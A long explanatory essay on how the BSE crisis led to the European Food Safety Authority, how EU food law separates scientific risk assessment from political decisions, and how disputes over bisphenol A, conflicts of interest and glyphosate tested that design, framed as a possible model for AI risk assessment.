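# EFSA's founding after the BSE crisis as a template for independent AI risk assessment

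## How the BSE crisis led to a separate food safety authority

The European Union founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 to assess the risks in what people and farm animals eat. EFSA's scientists give opinions on pesticides, additives, contaminants and animal diseases, but they cannot approve or ban a product. The European Commission (the EU's executive), the member states and the European Parliament hold that power.

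The arrangement depends on distinguishing risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific work of judging how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management is the political decision on what to do about the risk, weighing the science against cost, public wishes and other considerations. For example, an assessor judges how much of a pesticide a child can swallow without harm, and a manager decides whether farmers may go on spraying it. Some writers on AI governance want to separate the assessment of AI risks from AI policy in the same way. The food safety version was created after the BSE crisis, and its design owes much to what went wrong.

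Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal disease that leaves microscopic holes in the brains of cattle. Most scientists attribute it to prions, misfolded proteins that survive cooking. It spread through British herds because the feed industry ground up carcasses into meat-and-bone meal and farmers fed the meal back to cattle. People who ate BSE-infected beef could contract variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal and which killed mostly young people, years after they were infected. In the United Kingdom more than 180,000 cattle developed confirmed BSE, the authorities slaughtered more than 4 million to contain it, and 178 people have died of vCJD. While the EU was rewriting its food law, nobody knew how many people would die. In February 2001 the agriculture minister told the House of Commons that 86 people had died so far (Hansard, 2001),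 and some published projections were in the tens of thousands.

### Reassurance and its collapse in Britain

British government vets identified BSE in 1986 and were nervous about publicity from the start. That June a pathologist named Jeffrey examined the brain of a nyala, an African antelope, from Marwell Zoo and drafted a paper about a "scrapie-like disorder". Scrapie is an old brain disease of sheep that has never been known to harm people. In July 1987 Ray Bradley of the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory told Jeffrey that the paper did not have clearance, and that the chief veterinary officer was unlikely to approve it while it compared the disorder with scrapie. The paper came out in 1988 under a title that no longer mentioned scrapie. The blogger TSS (2008), in *BSE Inquiry DRAFT FACTUAL ACCOUNT DFA*, reproduced the inquiry papers that record the episode, along with texts from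 the European Parliament's own investigation.

In July 1988 the government banned feeding cattle remains to cattle. It also asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to assess the danger. Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. Ministers repeated only the first part of this conclusion. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, told fellow European vets that the matter was "more an issue of consumer confidence than consumer protection".

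The British government had already banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs from human food, which made sense only if there might be a risk. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. A week later, the European Commission banned exports of British cattle, beef and derived products to the whole world.

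In the BSE Inquiry's *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000), Lord Phillips, the judge who led the British public inquiry, and his colleagues rejected the charges that the government had lied and that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. Officials believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmist over-reaction, so they ran a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry called a mistake. They did not tell the public that a risk to humans was possible. They also did not tell the people who had to enforce the precautions, which helps to explain why enforcement was slack. When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed. Press accounts were harsher than the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* highlighted the word "sedation" for the policy. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* noted that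 the inquiry criticised nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers by name, but let the scientists off lightly.

That division of blame seems about right. The scientific error was ordinary. Researchers reasoned by analogy from scrapie and the analogy failed, but a more independent body would probably have started with the same one. The communication failure was worse, because an estimate that came with a warning was presented as a guarantee.

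Political control over scientific advice was a separate problem, and it included control over which questions scientists were asked. Southwood told the European Parliament's investigators that nobody had asked the working party whether British meal would endanger herds abroad, and that the answer would have been yes. Exports of the meal to the rest of the EU doubled from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989, just after Britain had stopped feeding it to its own cattle. But politicians also used scientists to avoid responsibility. The BSE Inquiry found that ministers sometimes waited for outside experts when government could have made better decisions faster by itself.

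### What failed in Brussels

The EU managed food safety through committees. On veterinary matters, a Scientific Veterinary Committee of experts advised the Commission, and a Standing Veterinary Committee of national officials then voted on the Commission's proposals. In *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*, Szawlowska observed that the parallel committees for foodstuffs formally assisted the Commission but in practice ran both the assessment and the regulation of risk.

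The European Parliament opened an inquiry in July 1996 and adopted its findings in February 1997. The inquiry committee held Britain most responsible but was nearly as severe about the Commission, according to the final text posted by TSS. Three quarters of the British cases occurred between 1990 and 1994. In those years the Commission suspended its BSE inspections in Britain, EU lawmaking on the disease nearly stopped, and, by the committee's account, national ministers did not debate it in the Council. The committee concluded that the Commission had dropped the inspections under British pressure. According to a Commission official's testimony, Meldrum had told the inspectors in June 1990 that BSE was a political matter, not a technical one, and that they had no authority to look into it.

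The expert group was compromised too. The Scientific Veterinary Committee's BSE subgroup almost always had a British chair, one of whom was Bradley, and a temporary Commission official who had worked at the British agriculture ministry wrote the minutes. At the four meetings for which the committee of inquiry cited attendance lists, four or five of the nine or ten people present were British. The inquiry acknowledged that this was partly because Britain had nearly all the cases and the EU usually drew its experts from the country with the disease. Still, the advice tended to match the British ministry's thinking.

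In an earlier draft of the inquiry's findings, from December 1996, Guy Legras, the Commission's director-general for agriculture, is reported as testifying that the Commission could not go further than the Scientific Veterinary Committee recommended, because the member states would then have voted its proposal down. The committee's opinion therefore limited how far the Commission could protect the public, and one government with a stake in the outcome had unusual influence over that opinion. The Commission department that handled the disease also managed the beef market. A note by Legras from September 1990 records an instruction from the agriculture commissioner, Ray MacSharry, as "BSE: Stop any meeting". Legras attributed the instruction to MacSharry's bad temper, an explanation that the drafters found hardly credible.

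In the final version of its report, the committee wrote of a "policy of disinformation", but The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis* reported that it did not accuse either the Commission or Britain of a deliberate cover-up. The British ambassador to the EU dismissed the findings in an angry letter, according to The Independent. Parliament endorsed the findings by 422 votes to 49 and gave the Commission until November 1997 to reform, according to European Sources Online.

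The Commission quickly moved the scientific committees from the departments that managed markets and industry to the directorate for consumer protection. Lafond's *The Creation of the European Food Authority* (2001) describes stricter selection of members, publication of opinions, including minority ones, and a Scientific Steering Committee to coordinate eight specialised committees. The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism* reported the opening up of the "hitherto secretive" committees and the Commission's announcement of 100 more food inspectors. Different departments now handled scientific advice and decisions, but both were still inside the Commission.

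### Where the division came from

The idea of separating risk assessment from policy choices came from the United States and predates the BSE crisis. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators still call the Red Book. It divided risk assessment into four steps: identifying a hazard, working out how harm rises with dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining these into a statement of the risk. The report called for agencies to keep this work conceptually distinct from choosing a policy, so that nobody could pass off a political preference as a scientific finding.

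The Red Book also advised against moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies into a separate organisation. Assessors who lost contact with regulators might study the wrong questions or give their answers too late. Moving the scientists would also not remove the value judgements from their work. When data run out, assessors have to choose assumptions, which can be more or less cautious. For example, they may have to decide whether to assume that a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses also does so in people at low doses. The Red Book instead recommended writing down the assumptions in advance and letting outsiders review the assessments.

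The distinction reached European food law largely through the Codex Alimentarius, the body through which governments agree on international food standards under the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1997 Codex adopted a principle of "functional separation" between assessment and management, while accepting that the two sides had to interact. The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) cited this "generally accepted need" as a ground for creating a new institution. That went further than either Codex or the Red Book required, since functional separation can mean two teams in one building. The EU's 1997 arrangement was arguably closer to what the Red Book had recommended.

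### Dioxin, and a quarrel over British beef

Two events in 1999 pushed the EU towards creating a separate food safety authority. The first was a scandal over Belgian animal feed contaminated with dioxin, a group of highly toxic chemicals. The scientific committees had to put off other work to deal with it. The European Commission reported that the committees had produced some 256 opinions since the reform and were short of capacity, but nobody in the Commission was arguing that their advice was biased.

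The second was a dispute with France. From 1 August 1999 British exporters could again sell beef to the rest of the EU under strict conditions. The animal had to be between 6 and 30 months old, with traceable movements since birth, and its mother had to have lived for six months after the birth without developing BSE. The French government consulted its new food safety agency, AFSSA, before changing its rules. On 30 September AFSSA advised against reopening the market because its experts could not regard the risk of infected exports as "totally overcome". The Commission passed this opinion to its Scientific Steering Committee, which re-examined the evidence and kept its earlier view. France kept the ban, and on 17 November the Commission began legal proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against France on the main point in December 2001, and the French government lifted the ban the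 following year.

The conflict that Szawlowska presents as one between national and European scientific authorities was at least partly about which question to answer. AFSSA's experts considered whether the risk had gone. The EU committee considered whether the risk from British beef was comparable to the risk from beef elsewhere in the EU, and found that it was. Both answers can be correct on the same data. Choosing between the two tests is a decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to risk management, and separating scientists from ministers does not settle it.

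### The White Paper and the powers it withheld

In December 1999 three members of the Scientific Steering Committee, Philip James, Fritz Kemper and Gérard Pascal, delivered a report that the consumer directorate had commissioned. They thought the 1997 reform had improved the advice, but still proposed an independent European Food and Public Health Authority, which would cover public health and the environment as well as food. The Commission, now under Romano Prodi, published its White Paper on 12 January 2000. It proposed a food authority with a narrower remit, to assess risks and communicate them to the public.

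The European Commission gave three reasons for keeping risk management out of the new body's hands:

- Making law involves judgements about "the wishes and needs of society" as well as about science, and handing them to an independent agency could dilute democratic accountability.
- The Commission had to keep both regulation and inspection if it was to make sure that somebody acted on what the inspectors found.
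- An authority with regulatory power would have required a change to the EC Treaty.

The first reason is the strongest, and the health and consumer commissioner pressed it hardest. In a speech that the University of Reading hosts, the commissioner rejected law-making powers for the authority "with passion", because a treaty change had just given the elected Parliament a larger role in legislation. The legal reason is weaker than it looks. Under a 1958 ruling, *Meroni*, EU institutions could delegate only precisely defined executive powers, subject to review. But Lafond points out that a minor treaty amendment would have been enough to allow broader delegation, and governments were negotiating a new treaty that year, with a draft clause on agencies under discussion. Prodi opposed giving agencies executive powers under the Council, arguing that they would become "conflicting centres of power".

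Above all, the Commission rejected a European version of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which both assesses products and decides whether companies may sell them. Parliament's BSE committee had regretted the lack of such a body, and Prodi and the health commissioner, David Byrne, had often mentioned the FDA as a model. The White Paper was therefore something of a disappointment. BioCentury's *Trying to restore food confidence* (2000) remarked that Europe would not create an "FDA clone", and the food industry told Winestock (2000), a Dow Jones reporter, that the plan was useful but mostly symbolic.

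The European Commission's own Scientific Steering Committee raised a different objection in its comments on the plan, warning that if the authority's remit left out public health, it might be unclear whether the authority answered to public health or to the single market. The committee added that the next crisis could well come from a drug or an industrial chemical.

Few governments questioned the separation itself. At a Council meeting in March 2000, eight of them, including Germany and France, supported a sharp line between assessment and management, and only Luxembourg doubted that this was always practicable. Luxembourg wanted the authority to take part in decisions on individual products. A Commission memorandum on fisheries from that December, which Lafond quotes, supports the doubt. In it, the Commission concedes that when scientists set a "safe" level for a fish stock, they have already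 made a choice about acceptable risk, and that ministers may not fully understand the criteria behind it. Lafond therefore calls the clean line "a somewhat artificial exercise", but grants its main attraction, that people can see who is responsible for what.

After the BSE crisis, the Council and Parliament adopted Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, the General Food Law, on 28 January 2002. They added the word "Safety" to the authority's name, as Parliament had wanted, and left the decisions with the political institutions.

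## How the law divides scientific assessment from political decision

The General Food Law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), wrote this division into law. Article 3 adopts four steps of risk assessment much like those in the Red Book, and defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment" that considers "other legitimate factors" besides the science. Under Article 6, assessors must work independently, objectively and transparently, and managers must take their results into account but do not have to follow them.

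### The path of an opinion

Most questions come from the Commission. Under Article 29, EFSA must answer the Commission on any matter within its mission and give an opinion wherever another EU law requires one, as many product laws do. The European Parliament and the member states may also ask for opinions. EFSA can take up a question on its own initiative too, so it can assess a matter nobody has asked about. Southwood's working party, for example, was never asked about feed exports. A company submits a dossier, the file of studies supporting its product, under the law for that type of product, and cannot simply commission an opinion.

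Whoever asks EFSA for an opinion writes the first version of the question and provides background on the scientific issue and the EU's interest in it. EFSA can propose changes to an unclear request or refuse it, and it can decline to reopen a topic when there is no new science. It must give its reasons and, under Article 38, publish them.

Where EFSA gets its evidence depends on what it is assessing. For a new additive or pesticide, the applicant has to show that the product is safe and supplies the studies. For a contaminant, or a chemical that has been in use for decades, EFSA relies more on published research and data from national authorities, and it can commission its own studies.

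Panels of outside scientists write EFSA's opinions. The 2002 law created eight panels, on subjects from animal feed to genetically modified organisms. There are now eleven, with at most 21 members each. A Scientific Committee, made up of the panel chairs and six other experts, keeps the methods consistent and handles questions that no single panel covers. Scientists apply through an open call, and EFSA's management board appoints them on the executive director's proposal. EFSA's own staff do preparatory work, and working groups can bring in further experts, but the panel or the Committee adopts the opinion. Article 28 requires them to decide by majority and record any minority view.

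Commission officials may attend EFSA's panel meetings and, if invited, clarify points, but they "shall not seek to influence discussions". Article 37 requires panel members to act independently of outside influence and to declare their interests every year and at each meeting. These rules seem to be a response to the British-dominated BSE subgroup.

The 2002 version of Article 38 required EFSA to publish each opinion, including minority views, immediately after adopting it, and Article 39 barred EFSA from keeping its conclusions about foreseeable health effects secret. Article 40 lets EFSA address the public on its own initiative, while the Commission announces its own decisions. No minister or commissioner can hold back an EFSA opinion the way a British official once held back the nyala paper.

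The Commission then drafts a measure. For most technical rules, a committee of member state representatives, which replaced the Standing Veterinary Committee and several similar bodies, votes on the draft. Parliament and the Council adopt the major laws. Article 22 makes EFSA's opinions the scientific basis for EU measures, but Article 6 allows for other considerations. The law's preamble lists societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors and the feasibility of controls. Under the precautionary principle in Article 7, risk managers may adopt provisional measures when an assessment identifies a possible harm but the science remains uncertain. They must keep these measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

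EU institutions may disregard a scientific opinion only if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The EU's Court of First Instance held this in *Pfizer* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed and the advice of one of EFSA's predecessor committees.

### Limits, control and money

EFSA cannot authorise or ban products. It has no food inspectors, because Article 17 leaves enforcement and official controls to the member states. In an emergency, the Commission can suspend sales of a food under Article 53, but EFSA can only advise. EFSA also cannot overrule a national food safety agency that reaches a different conclusion.

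Under the 2002 design, the management board had 14 members plus a representative of the Commission. The Council chose the 14 from a longer list drawn up by the Commission, after consulting Parliament. Four had to have a background in organisations representing consumers and other interests in the food chain, and no country had a reserved seat until the Transparency Regulation changed this. The board appoints the executive director and adopts the budget and the yearly work programme, which it must keep consistent with the EU's policy priorities in food safety. Politics therefore has a legitimate influence on what EFSA studies, but the board has no role in adopting its scientific opinions.

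The EU's general budget funds EFSA, so the Commission proposes the amount and Parliament and the Council approve it. The 2002 law asked the Commission to examine whether companies should pay fees, particularly for processing dossiers, but Article 43 still does not provide for them. EFSA therefore does not depend on companies for income, although it relies on them for much of its evidence.

### Bisphenol A: one chemical, three agencies

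Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. A tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The Commission asked for a re-evaluation in 2016. EFSA consulted the public on its method in 2017 and, starting in December 2021, on a draft opinion. The draft proposed a limit of 0.04 nanograms per kilogram, according to the COT, the British government's advisory committee on toxic chemicals. The final opinion, in April 2023, set the limit at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than the 2015 figure.

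The limit dropped mainly because EFSA based it on a different harm. In 2015 EFSA had used changes in the kidney weight of mice. In 2023 it used an experiment in which pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing bisphenol A and their offspring's spleens had a higher share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. COT (2026) sets out the calculation. EFSA started from 0.53 micrograms per kilogram, a cautious estimate of the dose that raises the share of these cells by 40%. It converted this to an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, because mice and people absorb and break down the chemical differently. It then divided by 50, which combines factors of 2.5 for remaining differences between the species, 10 for differences between people, and 2 for uncertainty in the evidence. The result is 0.164 nanograms per kilogram, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

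EFSA's public announcement, *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk*, reported that people of all ages exceeded the new limit by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 (EFSA, 2023). For this comparison, EFSA reused intake estimates from 2015 that were based on data from 2008 to 2012. It acknowledged that restrictions since then might have reduced intake. The Commission had not explicitly asked for new estimates.

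Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected EFSA's limit for bisphenol A. BfR objected that the mice with extra Th17 cells were healthy, and that a large American study had tested rats for more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harmful ones. The mice in the key experiment had also lived in polycarbonate cages and eaten untested feed, so nobody knew how much bisphenol A they had taken in. EFSA had based its conversion from mouse to human doses on blood measurements from one or two animals over a single hour, and BfR estimated that this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. BfR set its own limit at 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's figure, based on reduced sperm counts in rats.

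| Assessment | Harm that set the limit | Starting dose in animals, per kg a day | Tolerable intake, per kg a day | For a 70 kg adult, a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | Kidney weight in mice | 8,960 micrograms | 4 micrograms (temporary) | 280 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | Th17 immune cells in mice | 0.53 micrograms | 0.2 nanograms | 14 nanograms |
| BfR, 2023 | Sperm count in rats | 26 and 50 micrograms (two studies) | 200 nanograms | 14 micrograms |

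BfR was still proposing a limit 20 times stricter than the old one. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* estimates adult intake at 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day, so the upper end is about twice BfR's proposed limit. The two agencies disagreed more about where to set the limit than about whether exposure deserved attention.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which encounters bisphenol A in drug packaging, also refused to accept the change. EMA (2023), its joint report with EFSA, explains why. EMA did not dispute that the mice had more Th17 cells, but it wanted direct evidence that such an increase leads to disease, and said that no study in animals or humans had shown this. EFSA replied that an early biological change is enough if the evidence as a whole points to a link with illness, and that the American rat study had not looked at Th17 cells in mice. The agencies concluded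 that they could not agree, because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of an adverse effect.

Medical Xpress (2023) called this a "rare public rift", but Article 30 provides for such disagreements. It required EFSA to watch for diverging opinions, share information with the other body and cooperate to resolve the difference. If that failed, the two had to publish a joint document setting out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA produced one with BfR and another with EMA, and EFSA and ANSES (2011), France's food safety agency, had already published one on the same chemical. Article 30 does not name a body to settle the dispute. The European Parliament and Council rewrote it in 2025 so that the document must also explain why the opinions diverge, including differences in method, but the agencies may still disagree.

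That left the choice to the Commission. It proposed a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food, and member states approved it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025). In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), the Commission followed EFSA on the science and also weighed factors outside EFSA's remit. Laboratories could not reliably measure bisphenol A at the level the new limit implied, so the Commission chose a ban over a tighter cap. It exempted certain filtration membranes, which remove germs from food and have no workable substitute, and the coatings of tanks holding more than 1,000 litres, because destroying the tanks would cost too much. Most products had 18 months to comply. Cans for fruit, vegetables and fish had 36 months, partly to avoid food waste.

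The Commission did not mention the objections of BfR or EMA when it set out the scientific case for the ban, though they could have changed the outcome. The old cap allowed 50 micrograms of bisphenol A per kilogram of food. Lowering it in proportion to the safe intake limit gives 2.5 micrograms under BfR's limit and 2.5 nanograms under EFSA's. The argument that nobody could measure compliance is much stronger at EFSA's level, so the Commission might well have tightened the cap instead of imposing a ban if it had accepted BfR's limit.

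### Can the line be clean?

The Red Book conceded that assessors cannot avoid value judgements, and Erik Millstone, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, has long emphasised this point. Somebody has to decide which harms count, which studies to admit and how much proof to require, and data cannot settle those questions. When scientists make these decisions without disclosing them, they set policy without a mandate, and politicians can present the result as pure science.

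The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a general version of the argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it ought to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The dispute between EFSA and EMA closely fits this description. An agency that acts on early warning signs will sometimes force a harmless material off the market, but one that waits for proof of disease will sometimes leave people exposed for years, and more data on mice would not settle which mistake is worse.

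Values explain only part of the dispute over bisphenol A. BfR's starting dose from one of the two rat studies was about 50 times EFSA's, because the agencies chose different harms. The remaining factor of about 20 in the gap between their limits came from how each agency converted animal doses into human ones and allowed for uncertainty. Whether data from one or two mice are enough for that conversion is largely a technical question, and BfR seems to have the stronger argument. COT also thought EFSA should have used a wider set of data for the conversion, and sided with BfR's limit overall. Some academic researchers have defended EFSA's figure, arguing that regulators neglect university studies that do not follow standard test guidelines.

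One reply to Millstone's objection, and one he largely agrees with, is that the value judgements should be settled openly and in advance. The Codex Alimentarius calls this risk assessment policy. Its 2003 principles make risk managers responsible for setting it before an assessment starts, in consultation with the scientists and other interested parties. EFSA published a protocol before it began assessing bisphenol A, but it wrote the protocol itself, and COT criticised the protocol for excluding relevant older studies. Article 29 offers a more political route by empowering the Commission to adopt guidelines for evaluating substances that need authorisation. Stating the choices as numbers also helps, because people can then challenge them as too lax or too strict. BfR, for example, designed its limit to protect 99% of the population with 95% confidence.

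Another reply is structured dialogue. Article 22 requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that assessment and management fit together, and the preamble calls for a stronger link between assessors and managers. Better discussion of the bisphenol A request might have produced up-to-date intake estimates, without which nobody could tell how large the danger was. But dialogue could also bring back the pressure that the law was meant to keep out, so it matters that EFSA publishes minutes and requests that were refused or modified.

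Article 6 is the most direct reply because it lets elected governments and the Commission openly consider values after the scientists have finished. This worked for the tanks and the filters, where the Commission gave its reasons in public and critics can argue with them. It works less well for judgements the scientists made in reaching their figure. The Commission explained at length why it exempted wine tanks, but when it set out the scientific basis for the ban, it did not explain why EFSA's standard of proof was the right one.

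## Whether EFSA became independent and trusted

EFSA's founders wanted its scientists to be free of pressure from governments and the food industry, and hoped the public would then believe them. EFSA has mostly kept governments from influencing its conclusions. It handled conflicts of interest with industry badly in its first decade and has improved since, though companies still supply much of its evidence. Nobody has shown that its creation made people trust food safety advice more.

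### Independence from politicians

The best sign of EFSA's political independence is that it publishes conclusions that EU institutions find awkward. Its 2023 limit for bisphenol A implied that the Commission's cap on the chemical was far too lax. When the European Parliament called in 2017 for the EU to phase out the weedkiller glyphosate, EFSA maintained its finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

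Governments could still exert influence through the national bodies that share EFSA's work. By June 2026, member states had designated 361 organisations to assist EFSA, according to its board minutes (EFSA, 2026). EFSA increasingly pays them to do parts of its assessments. Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi (2023), in *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a study for the European Parliament, pointed out that EFSA's definition of a conflict of interest leaves out national interests and political pressure. They expected problems with national pressure to grow as these organisations did more of EFSA's work.

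The BSE subgroup had the same weakness. Its British members had a conflict of interest even if they owned no shares in a beef company, because their employer had a policy to defend. In 2024 EFSA extended the rules for its working groups to people from the designated organisations who do the same work (EFSA, 2024). That helps with personal interests, but a form on which experts list jobs and investments is unlikely to reveal pressure from a ministry.

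### Independence from industry

In 2008 the head of EFSA's unit for genetically modified organisms left for Syngenta, a company that sells them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, later criticised EFSA for not examining the move properly. In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to run the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research organisation funded by food, chemical and biotechnology companies. EFSA considered the two roles incompatible. The day after she resigned, the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts for 2010.

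That October the European Court of Auditors reported that none of the four EU agencies it reviewed managed conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency had the most developed rules, but the auditors found shortcomings in both. The policies and procedures they examined mostly predated EFSA's stricter 2012 policy, and they did not try to establish whether a conflict had distorted any scientific opinion.

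Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2013 that 122 of 209 EFSA experts, or 58%, had conflicts of interest. In 2017 it put the share at 46%. The group counted direct and indirect financial links to companies anywhere in EFSA's field of work, including consultancy, research money and roles in industry-funded bodies such as ILSI. EFSA replied that the group had applied its own criteria instead of EFSA's rules, which judge most interests against the task of each expert's panel. Under those rules, research money from a feed company might bar a scientist from the animal feed panel but not from the packaging panel.

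EFSA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2017. Experts declare their interests over the previous five years, and those of close family. Working for industry or investing in it can exclude them from all of EFSA's scientific work. For many other interests, they must wait two years after the activity ends. The same wait applies to research funding if more than 25% of an expert's research budget comes from private sources. Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) welcomed the tighter rules on consultancy and the inclusion of research funding, but reserved judgement on whether the policy was a genuine reform.

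The next revision, approved in 2024, made the executive director responsible for scrutinising board members' declarations. Detailed rules for experts followed in March 2025. In its annual report for that year, EFSA (2026) counted 3,089 declarations from scientific experts and eight conflicts, four of them in pesticides. This rate is about 0.3%, compared with Corporate Europe Observatory's 46%. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a conflict, and some probably comes from experts who know the rules and do not apply to serve. Neither figure measures bias in EFSA's scientific opinions.

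The system also relies on people declaring everything. In its follow-up checks, EFSA compares a sample of declarations with documents such as the expert's CV but does not use outside sources. In 2025 all 30 experts in the sample had filed complete declarations, but 14 of 28 people working under grants and contracts had left something out, in some cases a job or consultancy. EFSA concluded that none of the omissions hid a conflict, but half is still a poor result, and EFSA is expanding this part of its work.

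Stricter rules also limit the expertise available to EFSA, because the people who know most about a new food enzyme, for example, may have learned it through company-funded work. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023, misdated 2020 on its cover), which EFSA commissioned, found that the 2017 rules had made it harder to recruit experts in fields where private firms pay for most of the research. EFSA increasingly invited such people as "hearing experts", who can contribute only in a limited way. It could also waive the rules when it found no suitable alternative, but did so for only about 0.2% of declarations in 2022.

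Parliament has repeatedly asked EFSA to judge every interest against the agency's whole field of work, which is close to Corporate Europe Observatory's approach. Economisti Associati warned that this would severely reduce the pool of experts, and Vos and colleagues accepted that it might conflict with scientific excellence. The evidence for the warning comes partly from EFSA's staff and experts, who would be subject to the stricter rules and tended to oppose them. Still, the problem is plausible. The evaluation suggested stricter rules for controversial subjects and lighter ones elsewhere, which seems sensible, but it is difficult to decide in advance which subjects are controversial.

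### Glyphosate

Even a panel whose members had no conflicts of interest would still depend on studies that companies pay for. This dependence became a public issue with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, which Monsanto introduced as Roundup.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly from studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. The EU was then deciding whether to renew its approval of glyphosate. Germany had prepared the first assessment, for which BfR wrote the health part, and EFSA coordinated a review by national experts. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

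Part of the explanation is the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard can cause harm under some conditions, while risk also depends on how much of it people encounter. IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer and does not estimate how many cancers they cause, so processed meat is in the same group as tobacco. EFSA also assessed risk and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight.

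But this explanation, which defenders of EFSA often gave, does not resolve the dispute, because EFSA's conclusion about cancer was also a judgement about hazard, and it contradicted IARC's. The two bodies considered different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also had unpublished company studies. They also interpreted some of the same animal data differently. IARC gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while EFSA relied more on comparing each dosed group with the untreated animals, and on how often such tumours appeared in untreated animals in other experiments.

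Company studies spare taxpayers the cost of the tests, follow standard methods and are subject to laboratory inspections. But outsiders could not check them, and a company could run several studies and submit only the favourable ones. From March 2017, the "Monsanto papers", documents released in American lawsuits, raised further suspicions about Monsanto's influence on research. In 2019 an analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that BfR had copied about half the text of its chapters on published health studies from the companies' application. BfR answered that it was normal practice to check an applicant's text and then reuse it. Copying makes it hard for readers to tell which judgements were the assessors' own, though it does not make a conclusion wrong.

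More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative, a petition that obliges the Commission to respond. The initiative asked the EU to ban glyphosate, to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities, and to set targets for reducing pesticide use. In December 2017 the Commission refused to propose a ban but promised a law on the transparency of studies. It also renewed glyphosate's approval for five years, after 18 member states voted in favour and nine against.

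EFSA had refused to release parts of the companies' glyphosate studies, citing commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled these refusals in two cases, one brought by the researcher Anthony Tweedale and the other by four members of the European Parliament. Because farmers release glyphosate into the environment, the court treated the studies as information about emissions, which EU law strongly favours disclosing. This reasoning would not obviously cover a sweetener or a food enzyme, so general disclosure still required legislation.

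In July 2023 EFSA reported that its new assessment had found no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects all the proposed uses of a substance. A reader of the headline could easily have missed that EFSA had also found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses, and gaps in the data on consumers' intake and on aquatic plants.

Member states failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval in October 2023, and again in November. France and Germany were among those that abstained. The approval was about to expire, so the Commission renewed it for ten years on its own authority, with some restrictions. Separating risk assessment from risk management had left governments responsible for the decision, and they could have rejected glyphosate because of public opposition or kept it to spare farmers the cost of losing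 it. But the separation could not make them decide. Many avoided the decision, and the Commission justified the renewal largely by EFSA's science.

### What the Transparency Regulation changed

The Transparency Regulation, which the Commission had promised, has applied since March 2021. Companies and laboratories must now notify EFSA before they start a study intended to support an application. If a notified study is missing from the dossier without a good reason, the application is invalid. This makes it much harder to hide an unfavourable result, at least for studies the rule covers.

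EFSA also publishes the dossier once it accepts an application as valid, so outsiders can examine the studies and comment during the assessment. Companies can ask EFSA to keep specific information confidential, and it issued 518 decisions on such requests in 2025. According to Vos and colleagues, no other EU agency published the studies behind applications so systematically.

When there is serious controversy or results conflict, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission verification studies with EU money. This meets only part of the citizens' initiative's demand, because companies still choose the laboratories and pay for most of the tests, and verification is meant for exceptional cases.

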